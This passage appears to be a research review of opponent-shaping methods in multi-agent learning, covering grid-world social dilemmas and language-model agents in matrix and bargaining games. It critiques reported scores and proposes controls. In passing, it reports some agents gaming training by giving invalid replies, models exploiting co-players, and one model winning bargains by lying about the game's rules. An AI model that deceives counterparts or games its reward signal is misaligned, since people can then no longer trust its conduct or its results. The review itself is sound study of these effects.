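The self-play column is misleading for a different reason. The normalisation gives the best entrant 1 and the worst 0, however close together or poor their rewards are. Two DUOS agents scored 1 but earned only 0.014 per step each, about 2% of the reward for full cooperation. The raw figure includes pairs of separately trained copies and the normalised one doesn't, but this is unlikely to make much difference. Two PPO learners scored 0.900. Most of the scale's range comes from Shaper, the worst entrant. The self-play variant of DUOS earned 0.075 per step and scored 1.257, which implies that two Shaper agents lost very roughly 0.2 each per step.

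If both players in a pairing cooperated fully, their scores would add up to about 1.2 per step. The sum falls when players take each other's coins. The highest sum in any of the ten pairings was 0.014, between DUOS and the PPO learner, so no pair cooperated. The tournament ranking therefore reflects how well the agents compete for coins.

The sums for Shaper's four pairings lie between −0.27 and −0.22, while the other six lie between −0.05 and 0.01. Shaper caused about the same deficit whoever it met, as an agent with a fixed habit of taking the other player's coins would. In the 600-episode trials of Khan and colleagues, however, Shaper and its learner had a sum of +1.28 per episode, compared with −3.3 per episode in the 16-episode trials. If Shaper had the same habit in both experiments, the learner in the long trials must have developed a marked preference for its own colour, which the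 learner in the short trials had no time to develop. A shaped learner would produce this pattern, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different naive learners.

Even a direct measurement of the co-player can mislead if the pass mark is too low. Before they entered the Reciprocator, Lee and colleagues tested whether it could shape a naive learner in this game. They measured the share of the learner's coins that were its own colour and set the pass mark at 0.52, just above the 0.50 expected from a player who ignores colour. The learner averaged 0.617 and passed in all four runs. In two controls, where two naive learners played each other, the shares were 0.473 and 0.531. Because one control also passed, Lee and colleagues called the check uninformative.

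The experimenter can avoid this by setting the threshold from the control runs. The two control runs have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a threshold two standard deviations above the mean would be about 0.58, and the learner that faced the Reciprocator would score above it. But two runs are far too few to estimate a standard deviation. Ten or more control runs would take little compute, since they need no shaper.

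### What the game can still show

Each Coin Game run by Duque and colleagues took 30 minutes on one graphics processor, so researchers can run many controls. The game is the smallest common test in which an agent must learn from a board and take several moves to cooperate or defect. An agent that can't sustain cooperation on nine squares is unlikely to do so in a larger world. Zhao and colleagues found this failure in LOLA agents with recurrent networks, which learned to take every coin. With scripted players and a league, the game also gives a fair test of whether trained networks reciprocate.

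A Coin Game score can also support a claim of shaping. The most convincing result comes from the version of M-FOS trained with evolution strategies, although its average of 3.13 per episode against a naive learner is well below the Good Shepherd's 5.44. The learner it played against averaged 2.27, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for naive learners that play each other. Starving a beginner or outrunning a slower learner can't explain this result, because those lower the co-player's score and here both players gained. Unconditional cooperation is also an unlikely explanation. If M-FOS had never taken the learner's coins, the learner would have lost nothing, and its score would equal the number of coins it collected. That would be only about two coins per episode, fewer than a player who moves at random would collect.

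## The prisoner's dilemma in grid worlds with many-step actions

The Coin Game's board often shows what the players have just done, and an experienced player can keep a beginner from earning anything. To avoid both problems, Khan and colleagues also tested their agents in "IPD in the Matrix", a grid world based on the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD). Whether a player cooperates or defects depends on what it has collected.

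1. Two players appear on an 8×8 grid that holds cooperate tokens and defect tokens. Each player sees only a limited area, mostly in front of it, and starts with an empty inventory that the other player can't see.
2. A player collects a token by walking onto it. Its colour then changes, which signals that it is ready to interact.
3. A player fires an interaction beam at the area ahead of it. If both players are ready and the beam hits, they interact.
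4. The share of cooperate tokens in each inventory becomes that player's probability of cooperating, and both players receive the matching payoffs from a matrix game.
5. Both players freeze for five steps, during which each can see what the other had collected.
6. Both reappear in new places with empty inventories, and the tokens return to their old positions.

An episode lasts 128 steps and can contain several such rounds. The tokens move to new random positions when it ends.

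Suppose the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating alone, 5 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection. Player A holds one cooperate token and three defect tokens, so it cooperates with probability 25%. Player B holds one of each, so it cooperates with probability 50%.

| Outcome | Probability | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.125 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A cooperates | 0.125 | 0 | 5 |
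| Only B cooperates | 0.375 | 5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |
| **Expected payoff** | | **2.625** | **1.375** |

The player with the smaller share of cooperate tokens always earns more. With these payoffs its lead is 5 times the difference between the two shares, here 5 × 0.25 = 1.25.

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, where the game comes from, players receive these expected values as rewards. Khan and colleagues seem to do the same, since they describe two players with equally mixed inventories as receiving equal rewards. Other code may draw one token at random from each inventory and base the rewards on that pair. Player A would then get 0, 1, 3 or 5, with the same average but a standard deviation of about 2, and a learner would need more rounds to estimate its inventory's expected reward.

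### What the game adds to the Coin Game

In the Coin Game, taking one coin is itself cooperation or defection. Here a single token doesn't determine whether a player cooperates or defects, because the player can collect others before the interaction. Neither player can see the other's inventory, and each usually sees only part of the grid, so a player has to remember earlier rounds to know how the other tends to play. But tokens return to the same positions within an episode, so a player that remembers the layout can tell from the empty positions which tokens the other has taken.

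The rules also remove the main reason to deprive an inexperienced co-player of rewards. Neither player earns anything until both hold a token, so a shaper benefits if its co-player quickly learns to collect tokens and interact.

### How it departs from Melting Pot

Khan and colleagues rebuilt the game to run many copies of it at once on graphics processors, which Melting Pot's own code doesn't allow. Their version differs from the original in several ways, and *JaxMARL* (2023), a library of multi-agent environments, includes it under the name STORM.

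| | *Melting Pot 2.0*, repeated game | Version used for shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 23×15, with walls | 8×8, no walls |
| Token positions | The same in every episode | Random in each episode |
| Starting inventory | One token of each kind | Empty |
| What an agent receives | An image made of pixels | The contents of the grid cells |
| Episode length | At least 1,000 steps, about 2,000 on average | 128 steps |

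The 8×8 grid was the largest on which the researchers could train every method with their computing power. They randomised the token positions because an agent can solve even a large, partly hidden environment without memory if the environment changes too little between episodes. *JaxMARL* cites the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of combat scenarios, as an example, and Khan and colleagues report similar evidence in their own game.

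The starting inventories were emptied to make it easier to play a pure strategy. In Melting Pot, a player that starts with one token of each kind and collects six defect tokens still cooperates with probability 1/8. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), which puts language-model agents into that game, tells them to collect at least six tokens of one kind to commit strongly. With an empty inventory, one token is a full commitment. The change makes learning easier, but it also removes some of what was supposed to set the game apart. An agent still has to find a token, find its partner, face it and fire, but it no longer has to stick to its choice over many pickups.

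Results from "the prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix" therefore need to state which version was used. In the first release of the suite, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), the default rules removed the player with the smaller reward for 200 steps and let the winner keep its inventory. The name STORM doesn't specify the payoffs either. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) uses it for a coordination game with no dilemma, in which both players get 1 point if tokens drawn at random from their inventories have the same colour. That paper also has a variant in which agents can't see their partner's position and so can't react to what it does, which would be a useful control in shaping experiments.

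### The published rewards

The table gives the average rewards per episode that Khan and colleagues measured against new naive learners.

| Agent | Agent's reward | Naive learner's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 | 43.93 |
| The Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 | 40.51 |
| M-FOS, trained with evolution strategies | 15.49 | 23.88 | 39.37 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | 7.42 | 7.28 | 14.70 |
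| A trained naive learner, frozen | 6.33 | 6.96 | 13.29 |
| Two naive learners | 5.56 | 5.56 | 11.12 |

The frozen naive learner shows what experience of the game is worth without any shaping, which is less than 1 point. The beginner that trained against it earned slightly more than it did, so a practised opponent doesn't prevent learning here. M-FOS trained with PPO is only about 1 point better than this baseline. The other three shapers are far above it. (These are means, and for the Good Shepherd's co-player the median is much lower.)

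The player with the lower reward must have held the larger share of cooperate tokens on average. The Good Shepherd and M-FOS therefore cooperated more than the learners they trained with, which is the opposite of extortion. Shaper's own reward and the two players' combined reward were higher than with any other method, but the learner earned 2.4 points more against M-FOS and 2.9 more against the Good Shepherd than against Shaper. This contradicts Khan and colleagues' description of Shaper's outcome as better for both players than any other method's.

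The game was meant to require memory, yet the memoryless Good Shepherd reached 92% of the combined reward that Shaper reached and did slightly better than M-FOS, which has memory. An agent evidently doesn't need memory to teach a learner to cooperate in this game. Memory may have allowed Shaper to get an equal share of the gain, but we can't tell from this comparison, because Shaper's network also has 21,896 parameters to the Good Shepherd's 3,892.

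### Rounds per episode

The reward per episode depends on both the payoff per interaction and the number of interactions. Khan and colleagues don't report the payoffs they used in the grid. These can't be the −1, −3, 0 and −2 of their matrix games, since every reward in the table is positive. If they were 3, 0, 5 and 1, each interaction would give the two players between 2 and 6 points in total. The two naive learners would then have interacted at most 5.6 times per episode, and Shaper and its learner at least 7.3 times.

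Under those payoffs, some of Shaper's advantage came from meeting more often. That is a legitimate way to help both players, but an agent could also raise the score just by speeding up the game, without changing how cooperative either player was. The researchers recorded the number of interactions during training, and that number belongs in the results table next to the average payoff per interaction.

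The pace also affects what a learner can gain by cooperating. If two naive learners meet at most 5.6 times in 128 steps, their meetings are on average at least 23 steps apart. With a discount factor of 0.96, retaliation can deter a learner only if it comes within 16 steps. So the naive pair's defection may be due as much to the size of the grid and the discount factor as to the learners' failure to account for each other. Rerunning the baseline with a discount factor of 0.99 would test this.

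### The cost of a run

Training Shaper, M-FOS or the Good Shepherd in this game took about five days on eight graphics processors. The Advantage Alignment runs in the Coin Game took half an hour on one processor, about 1/1,900 of the processor time. Evolution strategies account for most of the difference. In each of 1,000 generations, 1,000 variants of the agent play a full trial of 64,000 steps. That is 64 billion steps in total, even if each variant plays only one game at a time.

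The published averages cover 100 seeds, which are almost certainly 100 test trials with different co-players. Training one method 100 separate times would have kept all 64 of the researchers' processors busy for two months. The standard deviations are therefore weak evidence of how much a second training run would differ. The computing time may also be why few later studies have used these grid worlds. The DUOS agent of Lee and colleagues, from late 2026, was still tested only in matrix games and the Coin Game.

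### How Shaper got its learner to cooperate

Khan and colleagues tracked the tokens each player collected over the trial. In the first 20 episodes or so, Shaper collected about 3.5 tokens per round, most of them defect tokens. The learner found and collected mainly cooperate tokens, then interacted and received some reward, which reinforced this behavior. By the end of the trial, Shaper was collecting about 3 tokens per round and the learner about 2. Cooperate tokens made up roughly 40% of Shaper's inventory and 60% of the learner's, compared with about 10% when two naive learners play each other.

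After taking the defect tokens, Shaper has to play them. Suppose it holds three defect tokens and one cooperate token, and the learner holds only cooperate tokens. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the learner's expected payoff is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 points. If the learner held only one defect token, its expected payoff would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 points. Defecting is still better for the learner, as in any one-off prisoner's dilemma, but it rarely experiences this. It can instead compare the 0.75 points it gets when it interacts to the zero points it gets when it fails to interact.

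Whether this counts as opponent shaping depends on what the learner has learned and how it behaves afterwards. If the learner would go for the defect tokens as soon as they were within reach, Shaper has only restricted its options, without changing its policy in the way that matters. If it would still pick cooperate tokens, Shaper has taught it something by emptying the grid. The rewards would be the same in both cases for as long as Shaper keeps collecting.

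The published token counts are consistent with the first account. By the end, Shaper took about 1.2 cooperate tokens and 1.8 defect tokens per round. If the grid started with three of each (the paper doesn't give the number, but the players' totals imply at least five tokens), 1.8 cooperate tokens and 1.2 defect tokens were left. A learner that picked among those at random would end up with 60% cooperate tokens, which matches the reported figure. With four of each, it would end up with 56%. So the learner's inventory isn't evidence that it prefers to cooperate.

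It does suggest that the learner lacked the preference for defecting that naive learners normally acquire. An untrained agent picks up tokens indiscriminately, and Shaper may have kept it in that state by removing the experience it would have learned from. This would affect the agent's learning without teaching it to reciprocate.

This arithmetic is rough because the shares and token counts are approximate, and they don't fit the rewards well. Under the payoffs assumed here, a gap of 20 percentage points between the two players' shares would give Shaper a lead of 1 point per interaction, or 7 or more per episode, but its actual lead was 0.95. The payoffs may have been different, or the shares, which are averages, may have varied widely between trials.

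The researchers extended the trial to 1,000 episodes, but this doesn't settle the question because Shaper was present throughout and could keep removing tokens. Three other experiments would settle it.

| Experiment | Result if Shaper only limits the options | Result if the learner's policy has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the learner's updates from the start and let Shaper play as before | The learner's share of cooperate tokens is as high as in the normal trial | The share is clearly lower than in the normal trial |
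| Freeze the learner after the trial and put it on a full grid with a partner that leaves most tokens alone | It picks at random or goes for defect tokens | It goes on choosing cooperate tokens |
| Replace each token as soon as a player takes it, for the whole trial | The learner drifts towards defection, as naive learners do | Shaper still raises the learner's share |

The second experiment is the most direct, because it measures later behaviour with the options restored. It also needs no new training of the shaper. Running it after 20, 100 and 500 episodes would show when any change took hold. A negative result in the third experiment is harder to interpret, because Shaper never trained under that rule and might have found another way to shape the learner if it had.

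A scripted player that always collects the nearest defect token would be another baseline. If naive learners become as cooperative alongside it as alongside Shaper, then a few lines of code can reproduce the effect of Shaper's five days of training.

### Matching pennies in the Matrix

Khan and colleagues also used the same grid for matching pennies, with tokens that stand for heads and tails. The effects of shaping were small. Shaper averaged 0.14 per episode, M-FOS 0.11 with evolution strategies and 0.04 with PPO, and the Good Shepherd 0.00. In the repeated matrix version, Shaper averaged 0.9 per round.

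Two naive learners, the natural baseline, did not score equally. The one in the shaper's seat averaged −0.10 and the other 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The game's value is zero for both seats, so this imbalance comes from the learners or the grid, and it is nearly as large as Shaper's effect. A frozen naive learner did worse, at −0.17, as expected of a fixed policy that favours one side. Shaper's result is probably real, since it is positive where both baselines are negative, but 0.14 points over an episode with several interactions is a few hundredths per interaction.

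The Good Shepherd's score also has a standard deviation of 0.00. This could result from collecting equal numbers of heads and tails, which is good play for an agent without memory and gives an expected payoff of exactly zero whatever its partner holds. It could also result from never interacting, which would be a failure to play. Only the number of interactions distinguishes the two cases.

Token removal may explain why the gains shrink so much. If the shaper wins on a match, as it did in the repeated matrix version, collecting the heads tokens leaves the learner with tails, so the choices differ and the shaper loses. A player that wins on a difference can guarantee a win this way without knowing how the learner learns. Training Shaper in both roles would help test this explanation. A much higher score in the role that wins on a difference would mean that controlling the tokens earns more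 in this grid than anticipating the learner does.

### CleanUp-lite

Meulemans and colleagues tested COALA-PG in a different kind of dilemma, in which the players share a resource that somebody has to maintain. CleanUp-lite is a two-player reduction of Melting Pot's Clean Up, a game for seven. The grid measures 5×4, with an orchard along the left edge and a river along the right edge, and both players see all of it. At each step:

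- A patch of dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35, if there is room.
- An apple appears in the orchard with probability 1 − P/3, where P is the number of dirt patches. With three or more patches, no apples grow.
- A player that walks onto an apple earns 1 point. A player that walks onto dirt removes it and earns nothing.
- A player can zap the other if it is at most two cells away. The zap works 90% of the time and freezes the other player for five steps.

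An episode starts with three patches of dirt and no apples, so neither player earns anything until someone cleans. One player can probably keep up with the dirt alone by staying in the river while the other harvests. This is good for the pair's total reward but very bad for the cleaner, so the researchers measured who cleaned and how often the players zapped each other, as well as the rewards.

COALA-PG agents trained only against naive learners earned more than agents trained by other rules, including M-FOS. Over the course of a trial, their co-players zapped less, the river was cleaner and there were more apples. According to the paper, the naive learners did significantly more of the cleaning than the COALA-PG agents. This exploitation was mild, because the learners still earned more than they did with the other agents.

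COALA-PG agents trained against a mixture of naive learners and each other shared the cleaning more fairly among themselves and zapped less than agents trained with the other rules. They also zapped less than when trained against naive learners alone. Each result is an average of five runs.

The paper plots the cleaning discrepancy, which is the absolute difference between the times that the two players spend cleaning. This can't show which player cleaned more. In the experiment with naive learners, the discrepancy was lower for COALA-PG than for the other rules. That is compatible with the learner doing most of the cleaning, but it isn't evidence for it. Each player's own cleaning time would show whether the learner did.

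Zapping has the same problem as the tokens. The orchard and the river are at least three cells apart, and a zap reaches only two. If one player cleans while the other harvests, neither can zap the other, however aggressive they have become. A fall in zapping may therefore result from the division of labour. Counting zaps only when the players are within range would show whether the learner had become more restrained.

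The researchers found that naive learners learned too slowly from scratch. A new learner has to discover that apples give reward, that they grow only when the river is clean, and that cleaning therefore leads to reward later. Learning to do this well would take too many episodes to fit in one trial, which had only five in the mixed experiment. So the researchers started each naive learner as a copy of one of the COALA-PG agents in training. The copy works immediately because both kinds of agent use the same network, but it remembers only the current episode and updates after each one.

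This makes the experiment feasible and rules out blocked learning, since the co-player already knows the game. But the co-player starts with whatever the shaper has learned, including any restraint in zapping and any habit of cleaning. Only the change in its behaviour between the first and last episodes can therefore result from shaping, and five episodes leave little room for change. The shaper has also trained against copies of itself and its fellow agents, so its success may not carry over to a learner with a different history.

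For the experiment with only naive learners, where a trial had 100 episodes, the settings list ten fixed starting policies instead of copies. The paper doesn't explain where these policies came from, and it matters whether they were random or already trained. A replication could first train a separate group of ordinary learners, save them at several skill levels, and start the co-players from those. The shaper would then face competent learners it didn't help train, and comparing results across skill levels would show how much its influence depends on their skill.

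## Testing shaping between language-model agents

In CleanUp-lite, naive learners were too slow to learn the game from scratch. Language models largely avoid this problem, because they can read the rules and make sensible moves before any training on the game. But a language model also has tendencies from its training text, and it can adapt to a co-player without changing its weights. Both make it harder to tell whether a good score comes from shaping.

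### Turning a matrix game into text

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) ran the first shaping experiments with language models. They tested their method, ShapeLLM, using two copies of the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 as the players.

1. Each player's prompt lists the two moves and the points for every pair of moves, and asks for a single letter, such as C or D. It doesn't name the game.
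2. The naive learner's prompt also gives both players' moves in the previous round. The shaper's prompt adds a count of how often each outcome has occurred so far in the trial.
3. Each model generates one token. Any token other than the two letters is an invalid reply and earns one point less than the worst payoff in the game. The round then disappears from both players' histories.
4. After an episode of 20 rounds, the learner fine-tunes its weights with PPO, using 100 moves from five parallel games.
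5. After five episodes, the shaper updates its own weights to raise its total reward over the trial.

The counts keep the prompt short, but they discard the order of events. A learner that switched from cooperating to defecting can produce the same counts as one that did the opposite, so the shaper has little direct evidence of how its co-player is changing.

Language-model agents can give invalid replies, a problem that ordinary matrix games don't have. Some shapers learned to give them because constant penalties made future rewards easier to predict, and the researchers had to adjust the training settings to stop this. The published scores leave out rounds with invalid replies, which made up 2% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and less in the other games. That is too few to matter here, but a test should report each player's rate of invalid replies.

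### Results in each game

The table shows the average reward per round after training. In the last column, both agents are naive learners, and one of them also sees a count of outcomes but is not trained to shape the other.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, learner | Learner with counts, ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 | −0.05, 0.05 |
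| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 | 2.60, 1.38 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 | Not run |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 | Not run |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating alone, 4 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 3, whatever the other player does. With the payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2 that Foerster and colleagues used, cooperating also lowers a player's own score by 1 but raises the other's by only 2, so the dilemma here is milder. The shaper's average payoff of 3.96 per round means that it defected while the learner cooperated in about 97% of rounds. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and finally cut it further.

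In matching pennies, the learner lost more than 99% of rounds, so its moves must have been almost entirely predictable from the previous round. Garcia Segura and colleagues cut the learner's learning rate tenfold in this game because learners otherwise settled on fixed moves. The shaper's learning rate was about 2.4 times the learner's in the main experiment and 45 times in a variant that listed the moves in reverse order. A slow learner is easier to predict, and these results don't show how much of the shaper's score depends on that predictability.

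In Chicken, a crash costs each player 5 points. The ten baseline pairs split evenly between the two outcomes in which one player goes straight and the other swerves. The shaper got its preferred outcome in all five runs, which would happen by chance 1 time in 32. It also got that outcome in all fifteen runs against learners with other starting policies.

Shaping benefited both players in the Stag Hunt. Nine of ten baseline pairs settled on hunting hare, although hunting stag is better whenever the other player does so more than half of the time. With a shaper, every run settled on stag. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, where the shaper earns 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, it led the learner to cooperate. In another test, the shaper's reward was both players' total. Cooperating then earns the shaper more whatever the learner does, so in equilibrium the shaper cooperates and the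 learner defects.

### What the ablation leaves open

The last column reports a test of whether the extra information alone explains the shaper's advantage. In Chicken, the player with counts got its preferred outcome in four runs out of five, but this pair happened to start with a bias towards that outcome. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the ordinary learner's moves, the starting bias reversed and the player with counts earned 1.00 to the other's 3.00 in every run. A shaper earned 2.99 against a learner with the changed letters. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that training to shape matters.

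The comparison still changes several things at once. The untrained player's counts reset after each episode, while the shaper's last for the whole trial. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the shaper also learned at a tenth of the learner's rate and updated a fifth as often. An agent can affect what a faster learner ends up doing just by changing slowly, so the comparison also needs a control in which a naive learner has the shaper's counts, learning rate and update schedule.

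A larger gap in the evaluation is that Garcia Segura and colleagues tested each shaper only with the learner it had trained with. They describe setting up that learner at the start of training and mention no reset, whereas Lu and colleagues and Khan and colleagues gave their shapers a fresh learner in every trial. Each score therefore describes the outcome for one pair and doesn't show that the shaper could lead a new learner to the same outcome.

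It is also unclear whether the learner could still learn by the end. A shaper can score 3.96 only if the learner defects in at most about one round in 75, so each update contained roughly one defection to learn from, or none. A learner that always defected would have earned at least 1 point per round instead of 0.10, but it would take a long time to discover this. The baseline learners did learn to defect from a similar start, which suggests that the shaper steered its co-player away from defection. Continuing the learner's training against the frozen shaper would show whether the learner eventually learns to defect. Extending the episodes to 50 and 100 rounds gave almost identical scores, but the learner's weights seem to have stayed fixed during these games.

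In the variant with the moves in reverse order, for example, both models cooperated in 99% of rounds from the start, and in some runs neither changed. The researchers added a training bonus for trying both moves, which they list among the shaper's settings. If the learner didn't get the bonus, the shaper may have scored 3.99 only by learning to defect against a co-player stuck on cooperation.

### Learning within the context window

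In ShapeLLM, the learner sees only the previous round, so any lasting influence on it must come through changes to its weights. Weis and colleagues instead studied influence through memory. Their agents were small recurrent networks, but language models can adapt in the same way.

The game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Each agent played half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a memory-one policy with five random probabilities. The agent wasn't told which kind of co-player it faced and had to infer this from the moves. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting if the researchers removed the random policies or told them who their co-player was, since in either case they didn't need to infer the co-player's policy during play.

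To find the mechanism, the researchers trained an agent only against random policies and then froze its weights. The frozen agent still adapted to each co-player within an episode, and a new agent trained against it learned to extort it. With one training method, A2C, the new agent earned about 1.25 per round, which under these payoffs leaves the frozen agent at most 0.5. When two such extorters trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation as expected, but some A2C pairs later fell back to mutual defection.

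Language-model agents can learn from their context, which changes what a "learning co-player" is. Experimenters usually measure the effect of learning by turning off the co-player's updates, but that control doesn't stop in-context learning.

| Co-player | When its weights change | What it remembers | How to stop it learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeLLM's naive learner | After each episode | The previous round | Freeze its weights |
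| Frozen agent of Weis and colleagues | Never | The whole episode | Hide or cut its history |
| Agents in their mixed group | During training | The whole episode | Do both |

Language models adapt in context. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 classical strategies. They detected a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds and adjusted, though they adapted less well than humans to changes in the environment. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives conditions under which reasoning models that update their beliefs about a co-player eventually play close to an equilibrium without fine-tuning.

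This kind of influence can occur without any shaper. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defected, played against each of three larger models that always cooperated with each other. Every pair fell into mutual defection within a 50-round game because the larger models were responding to a defector. An experimenter can tell such a response from a lasting change by clearing the co-player's context and giving it a new partner. Clearing the context removes whatever the co-player learned there but doesn't undo changes to its weights.

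### Games with bargaining and messages

Games in which a language model outputs one token per round use very little of what the model can do. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, built three ten-round games to test a version of Advantage Alignment for language models.

- The prisoner's dilemma labels its moves A and B and never mentions the game's name.
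- In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. The items' values change every round, and both players know them. Each player proposes how many of each item to keep. If the proposals exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the proposals.
- In Trust-and-Split, each player privately gets rock, paper or scissors. The winning hand makes each of ten coins worth 10 points to its holder, while the loser values each at 1. The players exchange one message each, then make proposals. The game reveals the hands and proposals before the next round.

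Players can lie in Trust-and-Split, but a lie can be detected one round later. If both players are honest and leave every coin to whoever values it more, each averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for every coin, they split the coins and each averages 27.5.

Ordinary reinforcement learning pushed every model tested towards greedy play in all three games. Advantage Alignment, applied to the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, averaged 41.6 per player in Trust-and-Split self-play. This average is misleading because two of the eight training runs ended in constant defection. If those two earned 27.5 per player, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum. Published results should therefore show each run separately.

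The agents also resisted exploitation. Against greedy agents in Trust-and-Split, they earned 26.2 to the greedy agents' 30.0, while agents trained on the players' total reward earned 17.5 to 50.6. A new model trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. A new model trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it, sometimes by asserting that scissors beats rock. Training a new model against a frozen one directly tests how a fixed policy affects a learner, without a long trial.

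A few lines of instructions to play tit-for-tat were enough to make an untrained model reciprocate in the text version of the prisoner's dilemma. The same approach failed to produce robust cooperation in the other two games, which are richer.

Training on richer games also takes more compute and is less reliable. A run took about 6 hours on one processor for the prisoner's dilemma and 48 for Trust-and-Split. In some failed runs, the model drifted away from the required reply format. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) found that training on wins and losses alone didn't reliably teach models to play hidden-role games, because the final result is a sparse and noisy signal. A shaper's trial-level reward is even sparser, so an agent that fails to shape its opponent in such a game may not have learned to play it.

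### Familiar games and sensitive wording

The prisoner's dilemma appears often in the text that language models train on, so a model may react to the game's vocabulary instead of its payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters the game with moves called Cooperate and Defect, and asked for an immediate answer. All three cooperated in every round. With the labels Circle and Square, they cooperated in 36% to 52% of rounds. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, their cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 39%.

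Even neutral labels affect how often a model cooperates. Garcia Segura and colleagues tried all 325 pairs of capital letters on their untrained model. It opened with cooperation 12% of the time when I stood for cooperation and X for defection, but 68% of the time with N and Y in those roles. The order in which the moves are listed also matters. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open-weight models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* and found that swapping the order of two listed moves lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

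Bin Tareaf also tested for memorised behaviour by changing the payoffs so that cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as a player might in the original game. Asking models whether they recognise the game cannot replace this test, because their answers did not predict how any of them behaved.

A model's initial habits matter most at the start of training. Piche and colleagues' models came from several families and started with different habits, but ordinary training led them all to play greedily. In a trial of five episodes, though, the co-player's starting policy can largely determine the score. If the co-player has a strong habit of cooperating, a shaper can exploit that habit without changing the co-player's policy.

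### Short games and short memories

As in other shaping tests, few rounds and short memories limit what a language-model test can detect, but longer memories also change how language models play. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds seven models could see, from 0 to 80, in games that continued with probability 0.99 after each round, up to 500 rounds. These games last about 99 rounds on average. The models cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. A ShapeLLM learner that sees one past round may therefore play differently from the same model with its full history, even before any shaping takes place.

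The number of rounds can also change how capable a model looks. In the collaboration task of *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), OpenAI's o3 completed about 15 tasks in 10 rounds and 80 in 30 rounds, more than five times as many tasks in three times as many rounds. The ranking of the models mostly stayed the same.

### Which studies ran which checks

| Check | Shaping and cooperation-training studies | Studies of untrained models |
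|---|---|---|
| Rename the moves | Garcia Segura and colleagues, with three letter pairs per game; Piche and colleagues, with A and B only | Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, with shapes; *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), with colours |
| Change the order or format of the prompt | Garcia Segura and colleagues | Bin Tareaf; *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) |
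| Use unfamiliar payoffs | Piche and colleagues, through item values that change each round | Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, with 48 random games; Bin Tareaf, with reversed incentives; *FAIRGAME* (2025), with harsher and milder dilemmas |
| Play against scripted players | Piche and colleagues; Weis and colleagues, with fixed memory-one policies | *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* |
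| Train a new learner against the frozen agent | Piche and colleagues; Weis and colleagues | Not applicable |
| Play 100 rounds or more | Garcia Segura and colleagues, after training; Weis and colleagues | *The Memory Curse*; *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* |

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each change of letters, order or format, so these checks show that the training method works under several wordings, but not that a single trained shaper does. A stricter test would train the shaper with one set of labels and payoffs, then pair it with a fresh learner that keeps updating, under new labels and payoffs. The experimenter should first measure how the untrained co-player behaves under the new wording, and run two naive learners under that wording as the baseline.

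## Choosing co-players, reproducing baselines and scoring

Besides the game, its wording and its horizons, an experimenter has to choose which agents the shaper will meet, which rival methods to compare it with, and how to turn the rewards into a score. Each choice can change which method ranks first. Lee and colleagues published one of the fullest comparisons so far, with a tournament for each of five games in which up to nine methods played each other in pairs. They reported the result of every pairing, so readers can rescore the tournaments.

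### What each kind of co-player shows

| Co-player | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learners with several learning rates | The agent can steer learners that ignore its influence | Whether it copes with strategic co-players |
| A copy from the same training run | Agents with a shared history can cooperate | Whether they rely on habits that only they share |
| A copy from a separate training run | The method produces compatible policies | Whether it is compatible with other methods |
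| Other shapers | The agent copes with co-players that also try to steer | Whether either agent changed what the other learned |
| An exploiter trained against the agent | How much a dedicated opponent can gain | Whether a better exploiter would gain more |

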